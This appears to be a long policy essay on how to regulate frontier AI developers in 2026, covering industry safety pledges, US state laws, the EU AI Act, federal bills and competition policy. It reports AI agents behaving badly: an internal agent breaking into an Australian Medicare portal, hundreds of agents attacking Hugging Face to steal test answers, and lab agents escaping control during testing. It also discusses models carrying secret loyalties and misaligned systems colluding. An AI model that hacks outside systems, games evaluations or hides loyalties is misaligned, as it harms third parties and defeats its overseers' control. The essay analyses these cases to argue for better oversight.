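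Amodei and Hassabis disagree about how much power the government should have. Amodei wants an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that could block a model's release. Hassabis proposed a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision and is funded by their fees. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing such a body in September.

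Altman is more worried about government going too far. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) describes an August interview in which he said he feared that a handful of companies or people would end up controlling AI. He thought fear of the technology could lead to this, because frightened people might give up a lot of liberty for safety. Wheatley took this as a reference to Amodei. Altman's concern is legitimate, since an agency that can block any model is itself a concentration of power, but his company also benefits when there is less government control.

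These plans are hard to reconcile with some of the political spending. Altman asked for outside testing while OpenAI's president helped pay for the campaign against Bores, one of the country's best-known authors of an AI safety law. The two positions may be compatible, since someone can want a federal testing body and oppose state laws. Leading the Future could make that defence much more convincing by spending as much to support a strong federal bill as it spent to defeat Bores.

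### The White House commitment

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page commitment. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia, Brockman for OpenAI and Musk for xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that the text asks each company to establish:

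1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, and that keep it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
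4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The text contains no penalties or new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that the companies "have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei was more cautious, saying that how to address the risks was "still under discussion".

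The original text set no deadlines, but the companies have since agreed to some. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

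Each developer chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies listed on American stock exchanges do the same for their accounts, but after the Enron scandal Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors and punish bad ones. No such board oversees AI auditors. An auditor that wrote a harsh report could lose its client, and people outside the company might never see the report. Meta's independent board committee has a similar weakness, because Zuckerberg has enough votes to replace its members.

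Most commentators saw the commitment as a decision not to regulate. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The administration hardly disputed this. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

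Other critics feared that the text would later become a barrier to competitors, because it says that turning these steps into law may make sense. Chen reports that 26 state attorneys general from both parties had urged Congress to pass laws on AI safety and transparency without shielding the leading companies from competition.

The fear of a barrier to entry is premature, since the commitment places no burden on anyone who did not sign it. That fear is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that the commitment is too weak to matter, but both could prove right if Congress required the same paperwork by law without giving anyone the power to act on the auditors' findings.

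### An agreement to slow down

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay urging developers to coordinate a slowdown. Altman, Hassabis and Musk publicly agreed. Amodei was addressing the reason Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone, which was that less careful rivals would carry on. If all the leading developers slowed down, none would lose its place, and researchers would have more time to find dangerous flaws before the next model arrived.

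The same slowdown agreement could be very good for business. Anthropic spent billions of dollars on research computing in the first half of 2026, largely because its rivals were doing the same. If they all spent less, each could keep its customers and save much of the money, so critics suspect the executives' motives. But a long slowdown could also hurt Anthropic badly, because it has promised to buy an enormous amount of compute and has told investors that it must keep up in automated AI research or lose. The executives' motives are therefore not obvious from the proposal.

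Whatever the motive, an agreement to slow down will not last if it covers only today's leaders. Chinese developers and newcomers would catch up within months, and the leaders would have to speed up again or let others set the pace. The agreement therefore has to cover companies that did not ask for it, but covering them could also protect the incumbents.

A rule that slows all developers protects the leaders much more than one that caps how far anyone can go. Suppose an entrant is one year behind. If a rule halves everyone's rate of progress, the entrant needs two years to reach the leaders' present level. By then the leaders have advanced by what used to be a year's progress, so the entrant is no closer to them. If the rule instead sets a ceiling at the leaders' present level, the entrant reaches it in a year and competes on equal terms.

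According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Altman and Brockman proposed on 30 November that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman added that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

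They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely next words, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and gives a single number, which would make a limit easier to write down.

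Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought limiting it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at difficult tasks without improving its predictions. A developer could then stay under the limit while its systems became more dangerous. This is a strong objection to using perplexity as the measure, but not to having limits.

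A ceiling could still favour incumbents if the evidence needed to pass it were very expensive to produce, or if the leading developers judged each other's evidence and everyone else's. Competing companies that agree to hold back a product may also break competition law unless a government approves the agreement.

### Four tests for a proposed rule

Motives are hard to prove, so it is more useful to examine the rule itself:

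1. Who wrote it? Companies can supply facts and drafts, but someone without a stake should decide what goes in.
2. Who enforces it? The enforcer should not depend on the companies for its money or its information.
3. Can entrants comply? The cost should rise with a company's size or with the danger of its models.
4. Does it constrain its sponsors? A company that supports a rule should have to give up something it would otherwise do.

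The White House commitment does poorly on most of these. The companies and the administration negotiated it between themselves, and the companies will meet regularly to set its detailed standards. Nobody can enforce it, so a company that ignored an alarming audit in February and released the model would break its word but face no penalty. The commitment does not burden entrants, because it does not apply to them. It constrains its sponsors a little, since several must now pay for an outside auditor by a fixed date and would be embarrassed to miss it.

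Amodei's agency does much better on enforcement, because a federal regulator that could block a release would not need the developer's consent. It could block Claude as easily as a rival's model, so Anthropic would be risking its own revenue. Congress would write the law, although it would probably borrow heavily from the developers. The main doubt is whether new developers could still enter the market. Certifying a new airliner takes years, and few companies can afford it. An AI agency could reduce this problem by testing models at public expense and exempting weaker ones. That exemption would fit the three executives' wish to regulate only the most powerful models.

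The FAA also shows how such an agency can weaken. It let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing had the engineers. Two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people in total, and a congressional investigation criticised the arrangement. An AI agency would also be tempted to delegate oversight to developers, since the people who best understand a frontier model work for the company that built it.

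A power to block releases would also not cover internal deployment. If an agency refused to approve a model, the developer could still use it to speed up its own research or plan its political strategy, while the public had nothing comparable. To constrain its sponsors where they could gain the most power, Amodei's agency would need authority over models companies never intend to sell.

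## Policies that make developers' claims checkable

An agency that could block a model's release would rarely do so if it knew only what the developer had told it. Lawmakers can give officials and directors other sources of information in five main ways: mandatory disclosure, incident reporting, outside audits, protection for whistleblowers, and direct access to a company's staff and records. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that use some of these. But none of those laws seems to have required OpenAI to tell Australia when one of its agents broke into an Australian government system in June 2026.

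### How each tool works

A chief executive could tell her board that a new model passed a test of whether it can help someone make a biological weapon, when nobody had run the test.

Mandatory disclosure would make her company publish the result. She could still publish a false one, but it would be a specific public statement, which is much easier to check than a reassuring remark in a board meeting. The company's own scientists could recognise it as untrue, and a prosecutor could use it.

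If a developer claimed to have run a test that it hadn't, an outside auditor would ask for the test log and find that there wasn't one. Whistleblower protection would let the scientist who should have run the test tell a regulator without losing his job. Direct access to staff would let a director call that scientist without the chief executive's permission. At OpenAI, board member Tasha McCauley learned about the early release in India only because an employee happened to take her aside.

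Incident reporting helps only once something has gone wrong, and nothing has yet, so it would not catch this lie. If a law lists the events that developers must report and sets a deadline, the chief executive no longer chooses whether officials hear about them. But the company still has to notice an event and decide that it is on the list.

### The chance of catching a false report

Suppose a developer files twenty safety reports, two of them false. An inspector has a 10% chance of checking each report and always recognises a false one. Both false reports go undetected 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), so the inspector catches at least one 19% of the time. Raising the chance of checking each report to 50% raises the chance of catching at least one false report to 75%.

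Real inspectors make mistakes. The last column shows what happens if the inspector overlooks half of the false reports that she checks.

| Chance of checking each report | Catches at least one if she never errs | Catches at least one if she overlooks half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | about 10% |
| 50% | 75% | about 44% |

The example also assumes that the developer can't predict which reports the inspector will choose. If it can, it will put its false statements in the others. And the inspector can only check reports that exist, so she has no false report to find if the developer never writes up an incident.

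The example also doesn't cover what happens after she catches one. A 19% chance of a small fine may not deter a company that would earn far more by releasing its model a month early, but the same chance of being fired might well deter its chief executive. A check that comes a year after the release may also be too late.

The example also leaves out tips. At the 10% rate, the inspector checks two reports on average. If an employee tells her which report to look at, one check may be enough. Protecting whistleblowers could improve the odds of detection more than paying for several times as many random checks, as long as somebody who knows the truth is willing to talk.

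### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and puts heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the main duties, which include publishing a safety framework, reviewing it every year, and publishing a report on each new frontier model. Every three months, a developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services an assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of its models, which outsiders otherwise have almost no way to examine.

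SB 53 also forbids developers from lying about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks. This fills a gap in fraud law, because the state does not have to show that anyone relied on the lie and lost money. However, only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

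SB 53 protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage critical safety risks. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. An accountant who discovered a faked test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also give their safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, and must share those concerns at least once a quarter with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. These reports are the closest SB 53 comes to giving a board its own source of information about the chief executive.

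New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* finds that the act requires the same safety frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk the same way.

New York is stricter in some respects. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does* lists penalties of $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will write and enforce detailed rules. That office may matter more than the larger fines, because its staff can follow the same few companies year after year.

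The version of RAISE that Hochul first signed also required a yearly independent audit with a published summary, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature later replaced much of the text with California's, which has no such requirement, and seems to have dropped the audit. Illinois has since passed SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026 and which requires yearly third-party audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026).

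### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator much stronger powers than SB 53 or RAISE. Every developer of a general-purpose model, one that can do many kinds of task, must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses a systemic risk. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

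These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to make older models comply. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $68 billion in annual revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion.

The Commission can also demand documents and have its own experts test a model, so it does not have to rely on the developer's test results. It can order a developer to withdraw a model from the European market. The main gap is that the rules mostly apply to models already on the market and largely exempt earlier research and testing.

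| Law | Who has the heaviest duties | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE | The same | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
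| EU AI Act | Developers with a model above 10²⁵ operations | Without undue delay | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August |

### Bills in Congress

Congress could override, or "preempt", the state laws before anyone has learned how well they work. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, released a draft that would have preempted them for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)).

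Their formal bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, the bill would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary names SB 53, RAISE and Illinois' SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, such as those against unfair business practices.

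In return, the bill would create stricter federal duties. Large developers would need a yearly compliance audit. The very largest would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier, which could see unredacted records at any time and would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The maximum fine for most violations would be $1 million per day, so a developer that broke a rule for a month could owe $30 million instead of California's $1 million.

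The June draft included whistleblower protections, but the July bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out. This is a strange omission from a bill about verification, since employees are most likely to know which records an auditor should ask for. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report AI dangers or security flaws. It does not appear to have come to a vote in either chamber.

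The FRONTIER Act has not passed either. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in a House committee. On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of an updated version, but not yet the full text (Targeted News Service). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft from Senate negotiators that would override state AI laws, give AI firms a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Any bill that has not passed both chambers when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

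### The Medicare breach

The clearest test of these duties comes from Australia, where Medicare is the public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

In the early hours of 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved public and non-public data.

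OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. The company wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, who said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

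SB 53 was in force throughout. If the breach had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI would have had to report it no later than 27 August, two weeks before it emailed Services Australia. But the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a fairly narrow list of incidents: tampering with a model that causes serious harm, a catastrophic risk that comes true, loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Only the last comes close to fitting, but the statute limits it to deception of the developer that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and taking files from a statistics portal probably falls short.

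California officials reached the same conclusion about a much larger attack. In July, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. A state emergency official told a hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI disclosed the attack voluntarily and that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later.

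Even a report to California might not have reached Australia. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the state may share incident reports with its legislature, its governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies. The list does not include foreign governments, and the public cannot get the reports through a records request.

The other laws would not have helped much either. RAISE was not yet in force, and it probably has the same gap because it borrows so much from California's law. The EU's rules largely leave out a company's research before release, and their definition of a serious incident covers harms such as deaths, serious damage and disruption of critical infrastructure. The FRONTIER Act might have applied if Congress had passed it, since its summary lists "loss of control" without mentioning injury. But OpenAI would have reported to the US Department of Commerce,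 not to Services Australia. Australia has no dedicated AI safety law, although its government plans to introduce one in 2027.

A much simpler law would have covered the case. It would require a developer whose model enters someone else's computer system without permission to tell the owner within 72 hours of finding out. Services Australia would then have known by 15 August. The law would not need to define catastrophe, and it would alert the victim, who could fix the security hole.

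That rule still would not have helped for the first 54 days, when OpenAI apparently did not know about the breach, because a reporting deadline can't start until the company finds the incident. Shortening that period requires an auditor to check whether the developer can tell when its own agents attack an outside system.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

The FRONTIER Act only partly addresses the risk that auditors will be lenient with the developers that pay them. It would license verifiers and have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, report on their independence every year, but each developer would still hire its own verifier. In a June paper defending the earlier draft, the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026) argued that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator. They probably are, but agility does not make them independent of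 the developers that hire them.

There is good evidence that changing who hires the auditor helps. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories normally chose and paid the firms that measured their pollution. The researchers randomly selected a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

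The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered most. Smoke is also much easier to measure than the danger of an AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised this problem with a federal framework that OpenAI had proposed, saying that its audits and risk evaluations relied on methods that "do not yet exist".

This is a serious objection to asking an auditor whether a model is safe, but it matters much less for ordinary questions of fact. An auditor can find out whether a company ran a test, whether the published score matches the log, or what share of the company's compute a safety team received. Several of the disputes about OpenAI were over facts like these. Checking what a model has been secretly trained to do is much harder.

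### Secrecy and access to records

Developers have good reasons to keep some things private. If OpenAI had published the flaw in the Medicare portal before Services Australia fixed it, criminals could have used it. A full account of a dangerous test might help someone repeat it, and rivals could use published details of training methods.

These reasons justify withholding information from the public, but not from a regulator who can protect it. They also did not prevent OpenAI from telling Services Australia privately. The usual compromise is a redacted public report and a complete confidential one. This works only if someone other than the developer can compare the two, because redactions can hide embarrassing failures as well as trade secrets.

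California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says he has had trouble getting even confidential records. He sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

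No court has ruled on these claims. Johnson (2026) asked OpenAI for comment, but his report, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, includes no reply. If the allegations are accurate, a regulator with a legal right to records can still wait months for them while the company trains its next model. A regulator with its own login to the company's incident database would not have to wait. Such access would be quite intrusive, but bank examiners already work inside the largest American banks.

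### Disclosure without the power to act

A regulator may learn that a model is dangerous and still lack the power to stop its release. Under SB 53, a developer could publish an honest report that its new model was extremely dangerous, release the model the same day and still be in compliance. Customers, journalists or insurers might react, but the state could not use SB 53 to block the release.

The EU can order a model off its market. The FRONTIER Act would go further in one respect by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's internal use as well as its release. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and the developer could challenge it in court. Disclosure laws don't give officials this kind of control, but they are still worth having first, because officials without good information would probably use it late or badly.

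### The cost to small developers

OpenAI once opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to toughen it. Tougher rules could burden OpenAI's smaller competitors most.

California's revenue threshold removes most of that problem. A developer below it is exempt from the safety framework and the quarterly assessments, but must still publish a basic report on each frontier model and disclose critical incidents. The FRONTIER Act sets a lower revenue threshold of $50 million, but its heavier duties apply only to developers that have also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years, and a start-up that has spent that much can probably afford an audit.

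Revenue is a poor measure of danger, however. A well-funded laboratory could train one of the world's most capable models, use it only internally and earn no revenue. It would escape the heavier duties in California and under the FRONTIER Act, even though outsiders would know less about it than about almost any other developer. Applying those duties to developers with either high revenue or high spending would cover such a laboratory without adding any burden for an ordinary start-up.

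## Policies that limit or spread control

A developer could pass every audit and still hold more power than any company should. To address this, some proposals would make it easier to compete with the leading developers, while others would restrict what anyone may do with powerful AI or put more people in charge of it. These aims often conflict, because helping rivals catch up can also speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

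### Competition law and merger control

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the cloud companies Microsoft, Amazon and Google and the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic to answer questions about their partnerships, which involved more than $20 billion of investment. According to the FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), the cloud companies received large shareholdings, rights to some revenue and, in some cases, exclusive rights or a right to be consulted. They could also see confidential information about the developers' models, finances and customers, which could help them build competing products.

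The developers had to spend much of the investment on the investor's cloud. Suppose a cloud company invests $5 billion, and the developer spends $4 billion of it on cloud services that cost $2 billion to provide. The cloud company then pays a net $3 billion for shares that would cost any other investor $5 billion. An investor without data centres would struggle to match those terms.

The FTC staff took no view on whether anyone had broken the law, and the study did not require the companies to change anything. Ferguson (2025) partly dissented in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* and became the agency's chair three days later.

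Merger control can stop a company from buying its way to dominance, but only if authorities have the right to review the purchase. Nvidia has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the site where many developers share open-weight models, for almost $13 billion. Bologa (2026), in *AI Antitrust*, reports that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal could tie an important distribution channel to Nvidia's chips and software. Nvidia says the site will keep supporting other companies' chips. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU turnover, and Hugging Face's annual revenue is only about $150 million. Nvidia is challenging the EU's right to review an earlier purchase that fell below the threshold, and a court is due to rule in December 2026. Reviewing mergers by price as well as revenue would close this gap, because a high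 price suggests that a company is important even if its revenue is small.

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets rules in advance for companies that the European Commission designates as gatekeepers. On 8 December 2026, the Commission designated its first cloud services, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) puts their combined share of the global cloud market at about 49%. Within six months, Amazon and Microsoft must let customers move their data out continuously and switch between software services on their clouds, or risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Amazon plans to challenge the decision, and Microsoft objects that the Commission left out Google Cloud, according to *EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026).

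This should help a bank that wants to change providers. It would help Anthropic much less, because a right to move data doesn't obviously cancel a promise to spend $110 billion with Amazon. Kirkwood also notes that lawmakers wrote few of the Act's other rules with cloud services in mind.

The Commission has also acted on distribution. In July 2026 it ordered Google to share anonymised search data by the end of 2026 and to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features as Gemini by June 2027 (Gizchina, *The EU Just Ordered Google to Open Android to Every AI Assistant*, 2026). Google objected that giving outside apps such deep access would bypass safety guardrails (Siddiqui, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*, 2026). That worry is reasonable for any assistant that can act inside a banking app, but applying the same security tests to Gemini and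 its rivals would address the worry better than keeping the rivals out.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has proposed a special status for Microsoft's business software that would let the CMA write rules on matters such as bundling. More than a million British organisations use these products (Salvador, 2026, *UK regulator proposes new oversight of Microsoft business software*). The CMA must make a final decision by 13 February 2027 (*Proposed decision*, 2026). Computer Weekly's opinion article on a related British inquiry, *The UK cannot afford a box-ticking solution to cloud dominance*, warns that large technology companies often escape such measures unless their commitments are enforceable.

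A court or legislature could go further and separate Amazon, Google and Microsoft from their cloud businesses. Corrigan points out that the three use their own data centres at cost, while other developers pay a premium. A separate cloud company would have no models of its own to favour. But antitrust cases take years, and the damage may be permanent by the time a judge rules.

Competition law also does nothing about a founder's voting control and very little about a company that pulls ahead through its own research. It can even get in the way of safety. Four AI companies that publicly agreed to slow down now face a lawsuit alleging that the agreement is an illegal pact against paying customers, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026).

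### Public compute

Some experts want a government-run cloud where researchers and start-ups could rent computing power. Corrigan compares this to the US Postal Service, which competes with FedEx and UPS. A start-up could train a model without giving a cloud company shares or confidential information. Customers who stayed with private providers might also get better terms, because they could threaten to leave.

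The difficulty with a public cloud is its scale. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, mentions a reported European proposal to spend €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, or at most €20 billion a year. Four American companies expected to spend about $700 billion on data centres in 2026. A public cloud on the scale of the European proposal could serve universities, auditors and specialised start-ups well. To support a competitor to Google, it would have to give that company most of its capacity, and officials would then be choosing who reached the frontier.

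A government that owns the computers can also refuse to rent them to its critics. Sharing out capacity by rules that ministers could not change at will would reduce that danger.

Corrigan thinks more competition among existing cloud companies may be more practical than creating new private ones, because data centres cost so much to build that the market might consolidate again. Lawmakers could require cloud companies to make their services work with one another's and ban the fees that some charge customers for moving data out. That would cost taxpayers far less but would not add compute.

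### Open-weight release

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up much of its control over that model. It can no longer raise the price, cut off a customer or withdraw the model from use, because other companies can run their own copies. Publishing weights earns little money directly, so Corrigan suggests that governments support open models through grants and purchases.

Companies still choose what to publish. Dominant firms can release open models to attract outside developers to their own products. Corrigan notes that Mark Zuckerberg gave this as his reason for opening Meta's Llama models. A developer with a large lead could keep its best model private.

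A law could require companies to publish their models, but a company that had to give away every model at launch could not recover its costs. Requiring publication after 18 months would let it keep more of the profit. The delayed release would be useful at today's pace of research, but if AI made research ten times faster, an 18-month-old model would be as outdated as a 15-year-old model would be at today's pace.

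Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. People who have the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, so someone planning a biological attack could get the same help as a medical researcher. A secret loyalty could also spread with the copies, although researchers who have the weights are more likely to find one than customers who can only ask the model questions.

Open weights are a good remedy for high prices and dependence on a single provider, but a poor one for a dangerous technical lead, because they either come too late or give everyone the dangerous capability.

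### Buying from several suppliers

Governments could reduce their dependence on any one developer by buying AI for critical systems from several independent providers, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) recommend in *AI-Enabled Coups*.

Suppose each provider has a 5% chance of having hidden a loyalty in its systems. If an army uses one provider, there is a 5% chance that all its AI is compromised. If it uses three, the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 14%, but the chance that all three are falls to about one in 8,000. Whether the army is safer depends on what a third of its systems could do if they turned against it. The other two-thirds must be able to notice and resist, so no single provider should control communications or command for the rest.

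The calculation also assumes that the providers fail independently, but they may use the same cloud company or train on one another's outputs. Cotra worries that developers will train their systems in broadly similar ways, and that systems with bad goals could cooperate even if their goals differed. In that case, buying from three companies would give much less protection than the calculation implies.

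Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses an unlawful order, so the purchasing rules need to bind the head of government as well as the companies.

### Cotra's two proposals

Cotra would require companies that use a model internally to sell it to anyone who wants to buy it. This is meant to reduce the advantage a developer gets by keeping its best system to itself.

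In the earlier example, a tenfold speed-up at company A turned company B's three-month lag into two and a half years of progress at the old pace. If B could buy A's AI on the day A began using it, both companies would speed up together. B would stay behind by three months of progress at the old pace, which it could now cover in about nine days.

That assumes B has as much compute as A and can afford the AI. A could set a prohibitively high price, or keep nine-tenths of its chips for its own researchers and sell only the remaining capacity. It could also use a model for weeks while claiming it was still in development. A regulator would need to check prices, capacity and the date of first use, which is much more than checking that a product is on sale.

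Corrigan describes a rough precedent. In 1956, AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license more than 7,800 patents free of charge. Follow-on innovation outside telecommunications rose by about 15%. But AT&T settled seven years after the government sued, and most of its patents were far less dangerous to share than an AI that can break into computer systems.

Cotra's rule could hinder defensive work. Anthropic's Glasswing programme gave selected defenders early access to a model, but under the rule Anthropic would have had to sell the model to everyone or stop using it. Supporters could reply that a company shouldn't use a system for its own ends if it considers the system too dangerous for anyone else. A short-term exception for defensive work would be sensible, provided someone outside the company approved the recipients and the end date.

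Cotra also proposes training models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that make it hard for anyone, including the chief executive, to secretly train them otherwise. If a chief executive told an AI accountant to falsify the company's revenue, it would refuse, as an honest employee would. An AI police force would refuse to arrest opposition politicians without legal grounds. This would restore some of the protection that people now provide by refusing unlawful orders.

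The law is often unclear when AI systems must decide whether to obey a high-stakes order. Suppose a president declares an emergency and orders AI systems to close a newspaper, and no court has ruled on whether the order is lawful. Systems that obey until a court objects might help end press freedom within hours. Requiring court approval first might instead block a justified response to an attack. Developers or lawmakers would have to choose between these rules beforehand. Waiting for a court seems much safer for actions that are hard to undo, such as arrests and the use of force.

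A requirement to obey the law also doesn't prevent abuses that are legal. A legislature under one party's control could legalise surveillance of its opponents, and a chief executive could lawfully use a superior AI to plan a lobbying campaign. The proposal is most effective against coups and fraud, and least effective against a leader who can change the law.

Cotra says a third party would have to verify compliance with both rules. The verifier would need to see internal systems as well as products, because the OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal lacked the safeguards that the company's public models usually have.

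### Rules for use, loyalty checks and shared access

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers set rules for legitimate use of AI and build technical measures to enforce them. Their candidate rules cover military and cyber work, AI research, and general strategic work. A rule might require two authorised people to approve any use of the company's best system to plan a political campaign, with a permanent record of the request. Such rules could catch some abuses that the law allows. But they are no more binding than the company's other promises if it can rewrite them whenever it likes.

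Another proposal is to audit models for secret loyalties. An audit would have to cover how a model was made, because testers could miss a loyalty that affects the model's behavior only in rare circumstances. Auditors could look for unexplained training data, compare the model the company approved with the one it delivered, and check who had access to the training system.

Auditors checking a new model for secret loyalties could not rely on the company's own AI, because it might approve a successor that shared its loyalty. They would need either a model from before the suspected tampering or a comparably strong model from another developer. Several developers near the frontier would therefore make loyalty checks more reliable and the market more competitive.

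Davidson and colleagues also recommend sharing the most capable systems among several parties. For example, if a president's staff had an AI that was far better than any lawyer, the legislature and the courts could have it too. This would spread the advantage without making it available to everyone, including criminals. It is less open than Cotra's rule, so it carries less risk of misuse, but someone has to choose the recipients. If the company or the president chooses, they may leave out the people who would object.

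### Public ownership and redistribution

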